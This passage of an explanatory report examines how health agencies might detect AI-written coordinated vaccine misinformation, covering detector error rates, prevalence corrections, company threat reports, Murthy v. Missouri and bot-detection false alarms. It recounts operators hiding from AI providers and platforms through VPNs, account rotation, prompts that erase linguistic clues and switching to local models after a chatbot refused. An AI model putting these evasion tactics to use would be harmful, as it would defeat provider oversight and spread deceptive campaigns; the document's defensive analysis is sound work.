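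Trokhymovych and colleagues did not report separate results for native and non-native writers. An agency would have to measure the difference itself, using posts it knows people wrote without AI.

### Judging an account by twenty posts

An analyst can get much better results by judging accounts instead of posts. Suppose a detector catches 60% of AI posts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. The analyst takes 20 posts from each account and flags the account if the detector flags at least five of them. If p is the chance of a flag on each post:

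P(at least 5 flags) = 1 − Σ (k = 0 to 4) C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ

C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k posts out of 20. For an account that posts only AI text, p is 0.60 and the rule flags it 99.97% of the time. For a human account, p is 0.05 and the rule wrongly flags it 0.26% of the time.

These figures assume that the detector's errors are independent, so that misjudging one post doesn't make it more likely to misjudge the next. But people keep their writing style from post to post. Suppose the detector flags 41% of the posts of one person in ten, perhaps because they write formal English as a second language, and 1% of everyone else's. It still flags 5% of human posts overall, but the rule now flags 96% of the formal writers, or 9.6% of all innocent accounts, nearly 40 times as many as before.

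Operators also tend to keep using the same LLM. If the detector catches 95% of posts by half of the operators and 25% by the other half, it still catches 60% on average, but the rule would catch only about 79% of the AI accounts. Nearly all the accounts it missed would belong to operators whose LLM the detector recognises poorly.

The results on real bots give a rough estimate of how much this matters. The mBERT classifier had an AUC of 0.72 on single posts and about 0.97 when it averaged the scores of 20 posts per account. If the scores were bell-shaped and the errors independent, averaging 20 posts should have given more than 0.99. About ten independent posts would give 0.97, so about half of the evidence in the 20 posts was effectively redundant. Averaging still helped a lot, but many accounts in a health discussion don't have 20 posts on the topic.

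Visokay and colleagues found the same clustering on websites when they ran the open-weight Pangram model on pages from before 2022. There was very little AI text online then, so almost every flag was a mistake. The mistakes clustered by site, probably because the detector was reacting to site templates. On social media, a clinic that begins every post with the same official wording might be wrongly flagged again and again for a similar reason.

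Requiring a second detector of a different kind to agree reduces such mistakes. On 1.77 million old English-language pages, the Pangram model and Binoculars both flagged 5,278, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were independent. This rule would wrongly flag only 0.3% of human pages. However, the two detectors tended to miss the same AI texts. On one benchmark, each found about 72% of fully AI-written English texts, and the overlap in their misses implies that requiring both to agree would catch about 58%.

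### Estimating the AI-written share of a population

A health agency that wants to know whether AI text is flooding a discussion about measles needs to know the overall share of AI-written posts, not which posts an LLM wrote, and it can estimate that share without accusing anyone. Judging single texts can do harm. In October 2026, according to Visokay and colleagues, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains that a detector's "98% AI-generated" can't be read as a 98% probability that AI wrote the text unless you know how common AI texts are.

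The flagged share of posts is a poor estimate of the AI-written share because it includes human posts flagged by mistake and leaves out AI posts that the detector missed. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to find out how common a disease is. Their solution is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978. The flagged share is made up of correct and incorrect flags:

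flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 5% of posts, the true share of AI-written posts is (0.05 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.78, or 3.8%. In a sample of 10,000 posts, about 385 would be AI-written, and the detector would correctly flag 308 of them. It would also wrongly flag 192 of the 9,615 human-written posts, for 500 flags in all.

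If the specificity is 0.95 instead, the estimate is zero, because the detector would flag 500 of 10,000 human posts by mistake. If it flags fewer than 500 posts, the formula gives a negative number, which researchers usually set to zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does. There may still be AI posts when the estimate is zero, but the detector can't distinguish their number from its own mistakes.

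The estimate is therefore very sensitive to specificity. In the first example, changing the specificity by one percentage point changes the estimate by about 1.25 points. To measure a specificity of 0.98 to within half a percentage point, an agency would need to test the detector on about 3,000 human-written posts of the kind it intends to monitor.

Old texts are a good source of human writing for testing detectors. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) estimated how many scientific papers LLMs had written and measured its detectors' false positives on papers from 2020 to 2022. Visokay and colleagues used web pages from before 2022. The posts that EARS had collected by February 2022 also predate ChatGPT, so if WHO still has them, they would make a good test set in nine languages. They all concern COVID-19, though, and a detector might make different mistakes on posts about measles.

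The web study shows how much such testing can matter. The team had set the Pangram model's threshold to flag 1% of human texts in a benchmark. On real pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of those in English and 28.5% of those that combined English with another language. If it flagged 30% of bilingual pages today and had a sensitivity of 0.72, the corrected AI-written share would be 41% using the benchmark's 1% false-positive rate, but about 3% using the measured 28.5%.

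Pangram 4, the company's commercial product, wrongly flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages, while the open-weight model flagged 1,593. With so few false positives, the correction would hardly be needed. But every page had at least 500 characters, several times the length of an average post, and Pangram charges by the word.

### Why the correction goes out of date

The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but a new LLM can suddenly change the sensitivity. Suppose 10% of posts are AI-written, and a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 9.8% of posts. The formula correctly estimates 10%. People then switch to a new chatbot whose text the detector catches only 40% of the time. The flagged share drops to 5.8%, and the agency, still using 0.80, estimates that 4.9% of posts are AI-written, although the true share is still 10%.

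A detector's specificity changes with how people write. When an outbreak begins, many people copy official advice into their posts, and detectors tend to mistake formal, template-like text for AI. If 4% of posts are AI-written and the specificity falls from 0.98 to 0.95, the flagged share rises from 5.1% to 8%. If the agency still corrects for a specificity of 0.98, its estimate rises from 4% to 7.7%, and it might suspect a campaign when people are only repeating official advice.

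An outdated or inflated sensitivity figure also causes errors. Pangram's developers trained the open-weight model on part of a dataset called EditLens, and it scored almost perfectly on the rest. When Visokay and colleagues excluded the EditLens results, the model's measured sensitivity on fully AI-written English text fell from 0.90 to 0.73. Including them would have made the estimated share of AI pages about 20% too low.

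They dealt with these problems by giving each detector different error rates for different languages, text lengths and types of website, by allowing the rates to change over time, and by including the remaining uncertainty in their results. A health agency could do the same, but it would need fresh samples of text from each new model. It could easily get these by asking the model to write posts. Fresh samples of human writing are harder to get, because nobody can be sure that a post from 2026 was written entirely by a human.

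### Adding up scores over time, users and topics

Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, tries to find AI-written campaigns by combining detector scores for individual messages. Grimme added GPT-written messages to streams of real posts and tested several detectors on them. The best was based on RoBERTa, a language model often used for classifiers. Grimme then grouped the scores by time, user and topic.

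Grouping flagged posts in different ways can reveal different patterns. If forty accounts each publish one AI-written post about a vaccine on the same evening, the topic will have an unusual number of flags that evening, even though no account has enough posts to judge. If one account publishes AI posts on ten topics over a month, the pattern will stand out only when the posts are grouped by account.

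In tests with artificial campaigns, this approach recovered clear patterns of small campaigns. Grimme then applied it to data from the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content, along with coordinated activity across users, time windows and emerging topics.

The artificial campaigns are stronger evidence than the real election posts because Grimme knew which messages GPT had written. In the real posts, ordinary people taking up chatbots would also produce a growing amount of AI text. An operator who uses a fine-tuned model might be much harder to find than the artificial campaigns. The study is about politics, and a health topic with fewer posts would leave fewer scores to analyze in each group.

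It started from *Lost in Transformation*, an earlier paper by Grimme, Pohl and colleagues, which argued that simple similarity measures no longer catch campaigns once an LLM varies the wording. The Telegram experiments found that embeddings still catch the more prominent ones. Summed AI scores could add evidence there, since they depend on how the posts are written rather than on how alike they are.

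### When honest people write with AI

The main objection to relying on AI-text detection is that AI authorship is weak evidence of manipulation, because so many honest people now write with AI. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was highest, at 27.5%, among the least connected sites, which include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, and it was 5.8% on US government sites. These figures are for web pages rather than posts, but people probably use chatbots to write posts too.

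The account rule would also catch honest users. If a nurse has a chatbot polish 8 of her 20 posts, the detector that catches 60% of AI posts and flags 5% of human ones has about a 72% chance of flagging at least five of her posts.

According to idw, a German science news service, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026) for defences that track statistically unlikely coordination and the origin of content, instead of moderating posts one by one.

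A sudden, local change in the AI-written share may still be informative. Suppose 20% of the posts on a topic are normally AI-written, all by honest people. The same detector would flag about 16% of posts, or 592 out of 3,700 a week, the size of a typical UK category in EARS. A campaign that added 155 AI-written posts would raise the count to about 685. That is three standard deviations above the count expected from 3,855 posts at the usual 16% rate, and chance alone would produce an excess that large in roughly one week in 700. The EARS velocity rule, which needs about 560 extra posts, would not trigger.

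The calculation assumes that honest use of AI stays steady, but Visokay and colleagues found that the AI-written share of web pages has been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. At that rate, three months of ordinary growth would raise the flagged share by about 1.1 points, nearly two-thirds of the rise the campaign would cause. Recent weeks are therefore a better baseline than last spring.

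Comparing topics would rule out some other innocent explanations. If a phone update gives millions of people a button that rewrites their messages, the flagged share will rise for football and recipes as well as for vaccines. A new LLM that the detector recognises poorly would also affect every topic. If the share rises only in posts about one vaccine in one region, the cause is more likely to be local. It could still be innocent, such as a patient group sharing an AI-written template, so an analyst would need to look at the accounts next.

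This method also fails if text from the operator's model is hard enough to detect. In the example, if the detector caught only 16% of the campaign's posts, the same rate at which it flags everyone else's, the flagged share would stay the same no matter how many posts the operator added.

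## What social media platforms and AI companies can see

Suppose 300 accounts post against a measles vaccine in 300 different wordings. A health agency can compare only what the accounts published, while the platform can also check whether one person runs them all from the same two laptops. If the operator wrote the posts with a commercial chatbot, the chatbot's company may have all 300 in a single conversation, along with the instruction to make them sound like different mothers.

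### Records that outsiders lack

Platforms and AI companies record how people sign up, connect and pay, and operators try to hide these traces. Most of the tricks in the last column of the table come from cases in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026).

| Record | Who holds it | What it can reveal | How operators hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number, email address and sign-up date | Platform and AI company | Accounts that someone created in a batch | Phone numbers from the country where the fake person supposedly lives |
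| Devices and browsers | Platform and AI company | One computer behind many accounts | Separate devices for each group of accounts |
| Internet addresses | Platform and AI company | Accounts that share a connection, or connect from an unexpected country | Proxies and VPNs, which route traffic through another address |
| Payments | Platform (advertisements) and AI company (subscriptions) | Who pays, and in which currency | Freelancers in other countries |
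| Deleted posts and earlier names | Platform | What an account did before it turned to vaccines | Months of harmless posts before the campaign starts |
| Prompts and answers | AI company | The instructions behind a post, and its other versions | Running a model on their own computers |

A match in these records can have an innocent explanation. Nurses on a hospital's Wi-Fi share an internet address, and mobile phone companies often put thousands of customers behind one. Rare matches are stronger evidence of coordination, as they are with shared links. For example, thirty accounts that claim to belong to mothers in different towns but all log in on one phone would be suspicious.

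Companies also don't examine all the data they hold. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) write in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* that running a large model on every post is often too slow and expensive for a big platform, so platforms tend to save such models for ambiguous cases. Fact-checkers at Maldita.es, not Meta, exposed the AI-generated "doctors" on Facebook, even though Meta had their account records.

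### From one account to a network

One of the most detailed examples comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the company that makes the Claude models. It concerns a business that sold political influence to paying clients. Anthropic does not give the exact order of its steps, but the evidence fits together like this:

1. During a wider investigation, Anthropic found an account that used Claude to rewrite real news stories with opposite political slants for different audiences. Its prompts all demanded the same format, down to exact character limits and three or four internal links per article.
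2. On 11 September 2025, the operation's news websites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.
3. About 70 websites, which looked like independent local newsrooms, turned out to run on the same hosting setup. Someone had registered their domains from France within ten weeks.
4. The sites had matching X accounts, and more than 250 other X accounts commented on their articles. Most of the commenting accounts dated from June and July 2025, and many had AI-generated profile photos.
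5. Investigators traced the operation to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. They could not confirm which customers had paid for the articles.

An outsider could have collected much of the evidence in steps 2 to 4, because publication times, domain registrations and the age of X accounts are largely public. But the network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and a reader of any one of them would have had little reason to look up where the site was hosted. Anthropic could start from its own records, which included an account that tied the sites to one operator.

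AI companies can also search the web for text that their own models wrote. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. Simple text comparison can miss coordinated posts that don't resemble each other, but OpenAI could connect these six because it had a record of them in one answer.

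The match does not prove that one person ran the six accounts. They also seem to have posted material that ChatGPT had not written, and OpenAI could not confirm how the tweets had reached them. One account had over 600,000 followers, so its owner may have been a real person and a willing customer. It would still be useful for a health agency to know about six accounts that take vaccine posts from one source, whoever owns them.

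Operators sometimes also reveal their plans to an AI company. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group, probably working for Chinese provincial governments, that asked ChatGPT to polish its internal work reports. One report, which social listening would not have found, explained how to build believable everyday personas on Facebook, keep backup accounts and separate the accounts' activity so that the platform would not notice the coordination.

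Each company sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated posts promoting the "International Burke Institute", a supposed think tank in Israel. The users wrote their prompts in Russian, connected through VPNs and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian. OpenAI's investigators then checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from other people's work.

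OpenAI shared what it knew with Meta, which found 24 accounts and Pages on Facebook and Instagram. Meta could also see about $6,400 in advertising spending that OpenAI could not, mostly in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. OpenAI could not work out how the operators were connected to a handful of real people in Israel who seemed to represent the institute.

### What threat reports leave out

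The reports are good evidence that covert operators use commercial AI tools and that company records can expose them. Meta identified some use of generative AI, from profile photos to automated video production, in every covert network in its September 2026 report. It also concluded that behavioural detection still works against such networks because operators find it hard to hide every technical trace.

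That conclusion is less certain than the evidence about individual cases because it is based on the networks that Meta caught. The Burke Institute network is also an awkward example for Meta, since the lead came from OpenAI's records.

The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and presents them as its most notable and novel findings. Four of the ten cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) probably came from China, but that may partly reflect where OpenAI's investigators were looking, so it doesn't mean that 40% of all misuse comes from China.

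The number of networks a company disrupts also doesn't show what share of them it catches. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks, including ones involved in scams and cyberattacks, since it began reporting in early 2024, according to KERO's *Evolution not revolution*. That total would be impressive if there had been 50 such networks, but much less so if there had been 4,000. The companies' reports don't include estimates of how many networks they missed or how many innocent accounts investigators removed by mistake.

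Epidemiologists estimate hidden cases of a disease by comparing two incomplete lists, and the companies could do the same:

estimated total = (networks on list A × networks on list B) ÷ networks on both lists

If Meta found 20 networks in a year, OpenAI found 15, and five were on both lists, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60 networks, of which the companies would have found 30. The estimate would probably be too low, because careless operators are likely to end up on both lists and the companies tip each other off. The companies could reduce the error from tip-offs by stating which networks each had found without help.

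Most of the published influence operations are political, so they are weak evidence of how well companies detect health campaigns. The evidence from health is less encouraging. The Star's *Facebook has a health scam problem* (2026) reports that Reset Tech, a policy nonprofit, documented hundreds of thousands of Facebook advertisements selling unregulated health products to people in the EU between 2023 and 2026. Reset Tech called Meta's enforcement "inconsistent, retroactive and delayed". The Social Science Research Council's summary of Reset Tech's findings notes that pages behind such advertisements repeatedly broke Meta's rules on coordinated inauthentic behaviour but ran for years, because Meta mostly removed individual advertisements. These advertisers had to pay Meta, so the company had payment records for all of them.

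An AI company can see the text its service produces but not what happens to that text afterwards. Anthropic found one man in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. The company counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories but could not trace all of his output to the specific channels that published it.

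An AI company sees even less of an operator who runs an open-weight model. OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. Some weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The user's other reports mentioned locally run models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI found no sign that its own models had written the posts it traced, and it learned about the campaign only because the user asked ChatGPT for help with planning and reporting.

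Platforms can still catch such operators through their accounts. According to the user, platforms took down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. OpenAI could not check claims like this because only the platforms have some of the evidence.

### How a health agency can get or give information

Anthropic began investigating a pro-Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that tracks Russian influence in Africa. A health agency could similarly send an AI company 50 suspicious vaccine posts and ask whether its models wrote them and whether one customer made the requests. OpenAI already makes such comparisons in its own investigations, but no AI company seems to offer them to health agencies as a regular service. If the company found no match, the operator might still be using another company's model or their own.

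Companies share information in both directions. One of OpenAI's cases, a network praising Russia in African media, began with a lead from Meta. Meta also publishes technical indicators from the networks it removes, such as web domains, on the code-sharing site GitHub. A health agency can download these and check whether the same domains appear in its vaccine data. This takes little effort, but it can only find operators who reuse something from an earlier campaign.

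Meta runs an archive where vetted outside researchers can study formerly public content from networks it has removed, according to its *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). A university working with a health ministry could use the archive to test coordination detectors on real operations. But formerly public posts can't show whether Meta was right to link the accounts, and the archive contains nothing from networks that Meta missed. The EU's rules on access to non-public data could help with both problems, if regulators approve requests for such sensitive records.

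Health bodies also have some direct partnerships with platforms. In The Next Web's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’*, TikTok says that it works with WHO and Britain's National Health Service, but there is no indication that either receives account records as a result. The EU also has "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports of illegal content platforms must handle first. They could help curb the sale of illegal medicines, but most false statements about vaccines are legal.

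Police and security agencies can obtain more information than health agencies can. Meta shares leads with law enforcement, which can demand records and prosecute. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified* (2026) compares six US companies' policies and explains that US law permits AI companies to pass private conversations to the authorities in an emergency but does not require it. Differences between the policies therefore reflect the companies' own choices. The emergency exception is for danger of death or serious injury, so an anti-vaccine campaign would rarely qualify.

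### Murthy v. Missouri and what followed

Direct contact between US officials and platforms is the route that has narrowed most. During the pandemic, the CDC met with platforms, warned them about trends in misinformation and flagged example posts. The platforms often asked the CDC to check specific claims.

Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals sued in 2022, arguing that federal officials had pressured platforms into censoring lawful posts, including posts about COVID-19. In July 2023, a federal judge in Louisiana ordered several agencies to limit their contact with platforms, and an appeals court upheld much of the order. The case affected government contact with platforms before it reached the Supreme Court. The State Department cancelled a regular meeting with Facebook the day after the judge's ruling.

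In June 2024, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court reversed the order by six votes to three. The majority held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because they had not shown that the government caused the harm they complained of. The majority noted that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and often used their own judgment. The Court did not decide whether the officials had broken the law, so officials still had no clear rule about how much they could press platforms to moderate posts.

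In a January 2025 executive order, President Trump described the government's earlier contacts with platforms as censorship and told the Attorney General to investigate them. The next month, the Justice Department disbanded an FBI task force on foreign influence that had shared warnings with platforms.

The lawsuit ended with a settlement that both sides signed in March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree*. The judge has approved it, according to Particle.news' *Judge Approves 10-Year Decree Curbing Federal Pressure on Social Media*. For ten years, the decree bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and the government's cybersecurity agency from threatening to punish Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn or YouTube to make them suppress protected speech, and from directing or vetoing the platforms' moderation decisions.

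The decree protects only the posts of the individual plaintiffs and of Missouri and Louisiana officials acting in their official roles. Agencies may still call a post wrong, and may give platforms information to use as they wish. If an agency breaks the terms, the judge can only declare the statement void and order the agency to withdraw it.

A CDC analyst could therefore still send Meta a list of 300 accounts that seem to belong to one operator. The larger obstacle is political, because staff have little reason to send such a list under an administration that regards the earlier contacts as censorship. An analyst might also fear being investigated next. The decree does not bind health agencies in other countries, but they deal with the same American companies.

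### Should companies hand over more data?

The best argument for giving independent researchers more access to company records is that public posts often don't show whether accounts are run by the same operator, and the company that could tell may not be checking. With the records, researchers could also find out how often companies miss networks or remove innocent accounts, figures that companies have little incentive to publish.

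The objections are serious, particularly for health, because login records can reveal where a person lives and chatbot conversations can contain symptoms and diagnoses. A government that obtains such data to find campaigns can also use it to find critics. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that the Chinese government used Claude to judge how politically sensitive social media posts were and pick possible targets for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or closer monitoring.

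Reporting channels can also be abused. The Chinese user in OpenAI's report claimed that operators had provoked a dissident into arguing on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. The user also said that operators had sent a platform forged documents from a US county court, hoping for a takedown. A fast-track reporting channel for health ministries would need a reliable way to verify its users.

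Government surveillance can also discourage lawful speech about medicine. The Louisiana Attorney General quotes the three dissenting Supreme Court justices, who described the officials' conduct as "a far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign". The risk exists whether or not one accepts this description. In early 2021, people who posted about blood clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine might have looked like part of a scare campaign, but regulators confirmed a rare link that spring. If doctors and patients expect the government to examine their accounts, some will keep such observations to themselves, and side effects will be harder to detect.

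Control of health agencies can also change after an election. One of the original plaintiffs, Jayanta Bhattacharya, left the case because he had become director of the National Institutes of Health, one of the agencies he was suing. Anyone who wants health officials to have access to account data should be comfortable with their political opponents having it too.

These objections apply most strongly to handing over raw records, which a health agency mostly doesn't need. To avoid mistaking a campaign for public opinion, the agency needs to know whether a group of accounts probably has a common operator. A platform could tell it that without sharing names, addresses or messages. The platform could also publish a log of every request, and refuse questions about small groups so that an official could not use the service to investigate one critic.

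The agency would then have to take the company's word for the answer. An independent auditor with access to the underlying records could check a sample, including cases where the company found nothing. A court or government might demand the sensitive data the auditor holds, so the auditor should keep as little as possible and delete it quickly. Public reporting of government requests would also help, but only if it is prompt. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta postponed its figures on government requests for user data in the second half of 2025 until its next half-yearly publication.

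## How many false alarms to expect and what they cost

A platform may be able to tell whether one person runs a group of accounts, but a health agency first has to decide which accounts to ask the platform about. Any detector it uses to choose them will also flag innocent people. When campaign accounts are rare, even a good detector can flag more innocent people than campaign accounts.

### One campaign among 100,000 accounts

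Suppose 100,000 accounts discuss a vaccine, and 200 of them belong to a campaign. A detector with 80% recall flags 160 of the 200. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 998 of the 99,800 innocent accounts. Its precision is 160 ÷ 1,158, or 14%, so about six out of seven flagged accounts are innocent.

The same calculation in terms of odds shows where the problem comes from:

odds that a flagged account is real = (campaign accounts ÷ innocent accounts) × (recall ÷ false positive rate)

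Before the test, the odds that an account belongs to the campaign are 1 to 499. A flag is strong evidence that multiplies these odds by 80, but they are still only about 1 to 6.

| Campaign accounts among 100,000 | False positive rate | Campaign accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.3% | 160 | 299 | 35% |
| 200 | 1% | 160 | 998 | 14% |
| 200 | 16.6% | 160 | 16,567 | 1% |
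| 2,000 | 1% | 1,600 | 980 | 62% |
| 20 | 1% | 16 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 0 | 1% | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |

The 16.6% false-alarm rate comes from the hardest case in the wartime Telegram test, a quiet campaign. For campaigns that posted four times a day, Antonakaki and Ioannidis found a rate of at most 0.3%. The lower figure is uncertain because the test had only 195 real channels, and 0.3% of 195 is less than one channel. A detector with a true rate of 1% would flag none of them about one time in seven.

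The last row of the table may be the most common situation, since most topics probably have no campaign in most weeks. If an agency watches 40 topics of this size and only one contains the campaign, it gets about 40,000 false flags and 160 correct ones.

### Adding a second check

A second check can remove most of the false flags. Suppose it also has 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and the agency applies it only to the 1,158 flagged accounts. It keeps 128 of the 160 campaign accounts and 50 of the 998 innocent ones, so precision rises from 14% to 72%. But the agency misses 72 of the 200 campaign accounts instead of 40.

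This works only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Suppose the first compares wording, the second is an AI-text detector, and 300 of the 998 innocent accounts belong to members of patient groups who post from a shared template that somebody polished with a chatbot. If the detector flags 60% of these 300 and 5% of the rest, 215 innocent accounts remain flagged, and precision is only 37%. A test on a random sample of accounts would not reveal the problem, because the detector would still flag only about 5% of innocent accounts overall. An agency should therefore measure the second check's error rate on accounts that the first check flagged.

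In the worst case, the second check wrongly flags all 998 innocent accounts that the first one flagged. Precision then falls to 11%, which is lower than with the first check alone, because the second check removes 32 campaign accounts without removing any innocent ones.

Human reviewers could do the second check, but their accuracy varies a lot. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) tested 86 people over five days. Native English speakers had an F1 score of 0.516 at spotting bots, and non-native speakers had 0.153. The native speakers were in the United States, so familiarity with the topics may have contributed as much to the gap as language did. A ministry should probably use reviewers who know the place and the subject of the posts.

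Other users' accusations are not a reliable second check on whether an account is a bot. *You are a Bot!* (Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, 2023), the first large study of bot accusations on Twitter, found that people mostly use the word "bot" to dehumanize someone they are talking to, so an agency that relied on these accusations might only be measuring who is unpopular.

Asking people directly is slow but gives a different kind of evidence. *Using Epidemiological Test Diagnostics to Select Fraud Detection Methods* describes an online survey of families of children with chronic conditions, which attracted fake responses. The researchers evaluated fraud checks as if they were medical tests and found two that did better than chance. They also read every response and contacted respondents when they were unsure. They had no perfect standard for judging which responses were fake, but a sensible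 answer to a follow-up question is good evidence that the respondent is not a script.

An agency can test whether its flags are useful by checking a random sample before reviewing them all. If an analyst examines 50 of the 1,158 flagged accounts, about seven should belong to the campaign, and the chance of finding none is less than one in a thousand. If only 1% of the flagged accounts belonged to the campaign, the analyst would find none about 62% of the time. This assumes that the analyst can recognise a campaign account after looking closely, which may require the platform's help.

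### How Botometer mistook doctors for bots

The best-documented false alarms come from Botometer, a tool that scores Twitter accounts from 0 to 1 by how closely they resemble known bots. Hundreds of studies have used it, including some on vaccines. Botometer is meant to detect automation rather than coordination, but its errors show what can happen when researchers count flagged accounts without checking them.

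Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, collected scores from a bot-detection tool for 4,134 accounts over three months. The accounts belonged to politicians, obvious bots, and people and bots from the tool's own training data. The tool separated bots from humans fairly well, with an AUC of 0.85. But Rauchfleisch and Kaiser calculated that if 15% of accounts were bots and a researcher used a threshold of 0.76, as one well-known study had, 41% of the flagged accounts would belong to humans and the tool would miss about 80% of the bots. If the human accounts were German politicians', 76% of the flagged accounts would be human.

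These results imply a false positive rate of about 2.5%. In the vaccine example, where campaign accounts are 0.2% of the total instead of 15%, fewer than 2% of the accounts flagged at the same threshold would belong to the campaign.

Botometer's makers replied that some of the German politicians might have automated part of their activity. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians the tool had wrongly flagged and found only one who might have done so, because she automatically copied her Facebook posts to Twitter. They acknowledge that a later version performed better and recommend using the tool only alongside manual checks.

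The most relevant health example is a study of vaccine-related tweets from 2017 to 2019, which used Botometer to classify 197,971 of about 5.1 million accounts as bots. For *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) sampled every 1,500th account on the list, 132 in all. Eleven no longer existed. They judged 116 of the other 121 to be human, with no sign of automation, including a paediatrician in California, a paediatric nurse practitioner in New York and a public health officer from Uganda. The remaining five used some automation, but none spread vaccine-critical material. At least two people were on the list because a tweet they had shared about a sick golden retriever contained the word "vaccinations".

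The sample is good evidence that most of the flags were wrong, but it can't rule out a few thousand malicious accounts. Finding no malicious accounts among 121 is compatible with a true share of up to about 2.5%, or nearly 5,000 of the 197,971 flagged accounts. The deleted accounts may also have been more likely to be malicious than the others. The errors don't overturn the original study's conclusion that bots played a limited role, because removing the false flags makes that role even smaller.

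Other checks also found false alarms. Gallwitz and Kreil cite a study of tweets about masks in which Botometer flagged 29 of 500 accounts, but researchers who examined all 500 by hand found no bots. In a study of opinions on vaccines, 67 of the 68 flagged accounts were human. In *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of people who share and discuss fake news, Botometer scored 272 accounts above 0.4, but reviewers suspected only 11 of them of being bots.

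New and quiet users are especially at risk of being mistaken for bots. In a sample of 109 supposed bots among the followers of German political parties, Gallwitz and Kreil found no real bots, and over a fifth of the accounts had tweeted only once. During an outbreak, a worried parent who opens an account to ask a single question about a vaccine could be mistaken for a bot too.

Gallwitz and Kreil also argue that counting flagged accounts is circular, since choosing a threshold amounts to assuming how many bots there are. This is a fair criticism of raw counts, but the Rogan–Gladen correction can estimate the share of bots without assuming it if someone has measured the error rates on similar accounts. Few Botometer users had measured them, and the rates were unstable. In Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's data, 27% of the obvious bots crossed the 0.76 threshold at least once within three months.

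### Real people accused of working for foreign governments

Governments have made similar mistakes. In May 2020, the US State Department said it had uncovered a network of fake Twitter accounts that spread Chinese propaganda about COVID-19. Twitter's first review of more than 5,000 of the accounts found that many belonged to governments, non-governmental organisations and journalists, according to CNN's *Twitter disputes State Department claims China coordinated coronavirus disinformation accounts*. Some of the accounts had criticised Chinese positions.

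The department's evidence included accounts that followed the same Chinese diplomats, praised China's response and were most active during Beijing business hours. Journalists who cover China would follow the same diplomats, and Singapore, Manila and Perth share Beijing's time zone. The department stood by its overall analysis, replying that the list was a small sample of nearly 250,000 accounts and that any sample would include some authentic ones. Any sample would, but the department had announced the network before anyone had established how many of the accounts were authentic.

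*Twitter removes more than 32,000 propaganda accounts* (Sebenius, 2020) reported that Twitter removed 23,750 accounts tied to China in June 2020, so a real network did exist. An agency can therefore be right that a campaign exists and still accuse the wrong people.

Public dashboards can also lead people to mislabel real users. Hamilton 68, which the Alliance for Securing Democracy ran from August 2017 to December 2018, showed the topics popular with more than 600 Twitter accounts that the Alliance linked to Russian influence. An algorithm picked the accounts, and the team did not review each one. Journalists and politicians often described them all as Russian bots. The Daily Dot reports that a Twitter review found only 36 of 644 accounts registered in Russia. The Washington Times (2023) quotes Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of trust and safety, complaining that real people had been labelled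 "without evidence or recourse".

The registration figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because Russian operators can register accounts elsewhere and the dashboard was also meant to include foreigners who amplified Russian messages. In its *Fact Sheet*, the Alliance for Securing Democracy points out that it never published the list and that it repeatedly explained that some of the accounts belonged to real users. People still misread the dashboard. A health ministry that published a dashboard of "suspected vaccine campaigns" could expect similar misreadings, even with careful footnotes.

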